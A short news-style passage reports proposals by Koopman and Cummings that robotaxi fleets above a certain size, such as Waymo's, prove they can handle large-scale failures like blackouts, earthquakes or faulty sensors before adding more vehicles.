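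Koopman and Cummings propose additional permit requirements for fleets above a certain size, under which a company would have to show that it can handle a large-scale failure. Koopman would ask for proof that the vehicles can cope with an earthquake, and called the blackout "just a shot across the bow". Waymo says it is adapting procedures from its early deployments to its present scale. A permit rule would make the company demonstrate that it can operate safely at a larger scale before it adds more cars. The test could include vehicles with real or simulated faults, such as a failed lidar, because a test using only fully working vehicles would not show whether remote staff can manage faulty ones.
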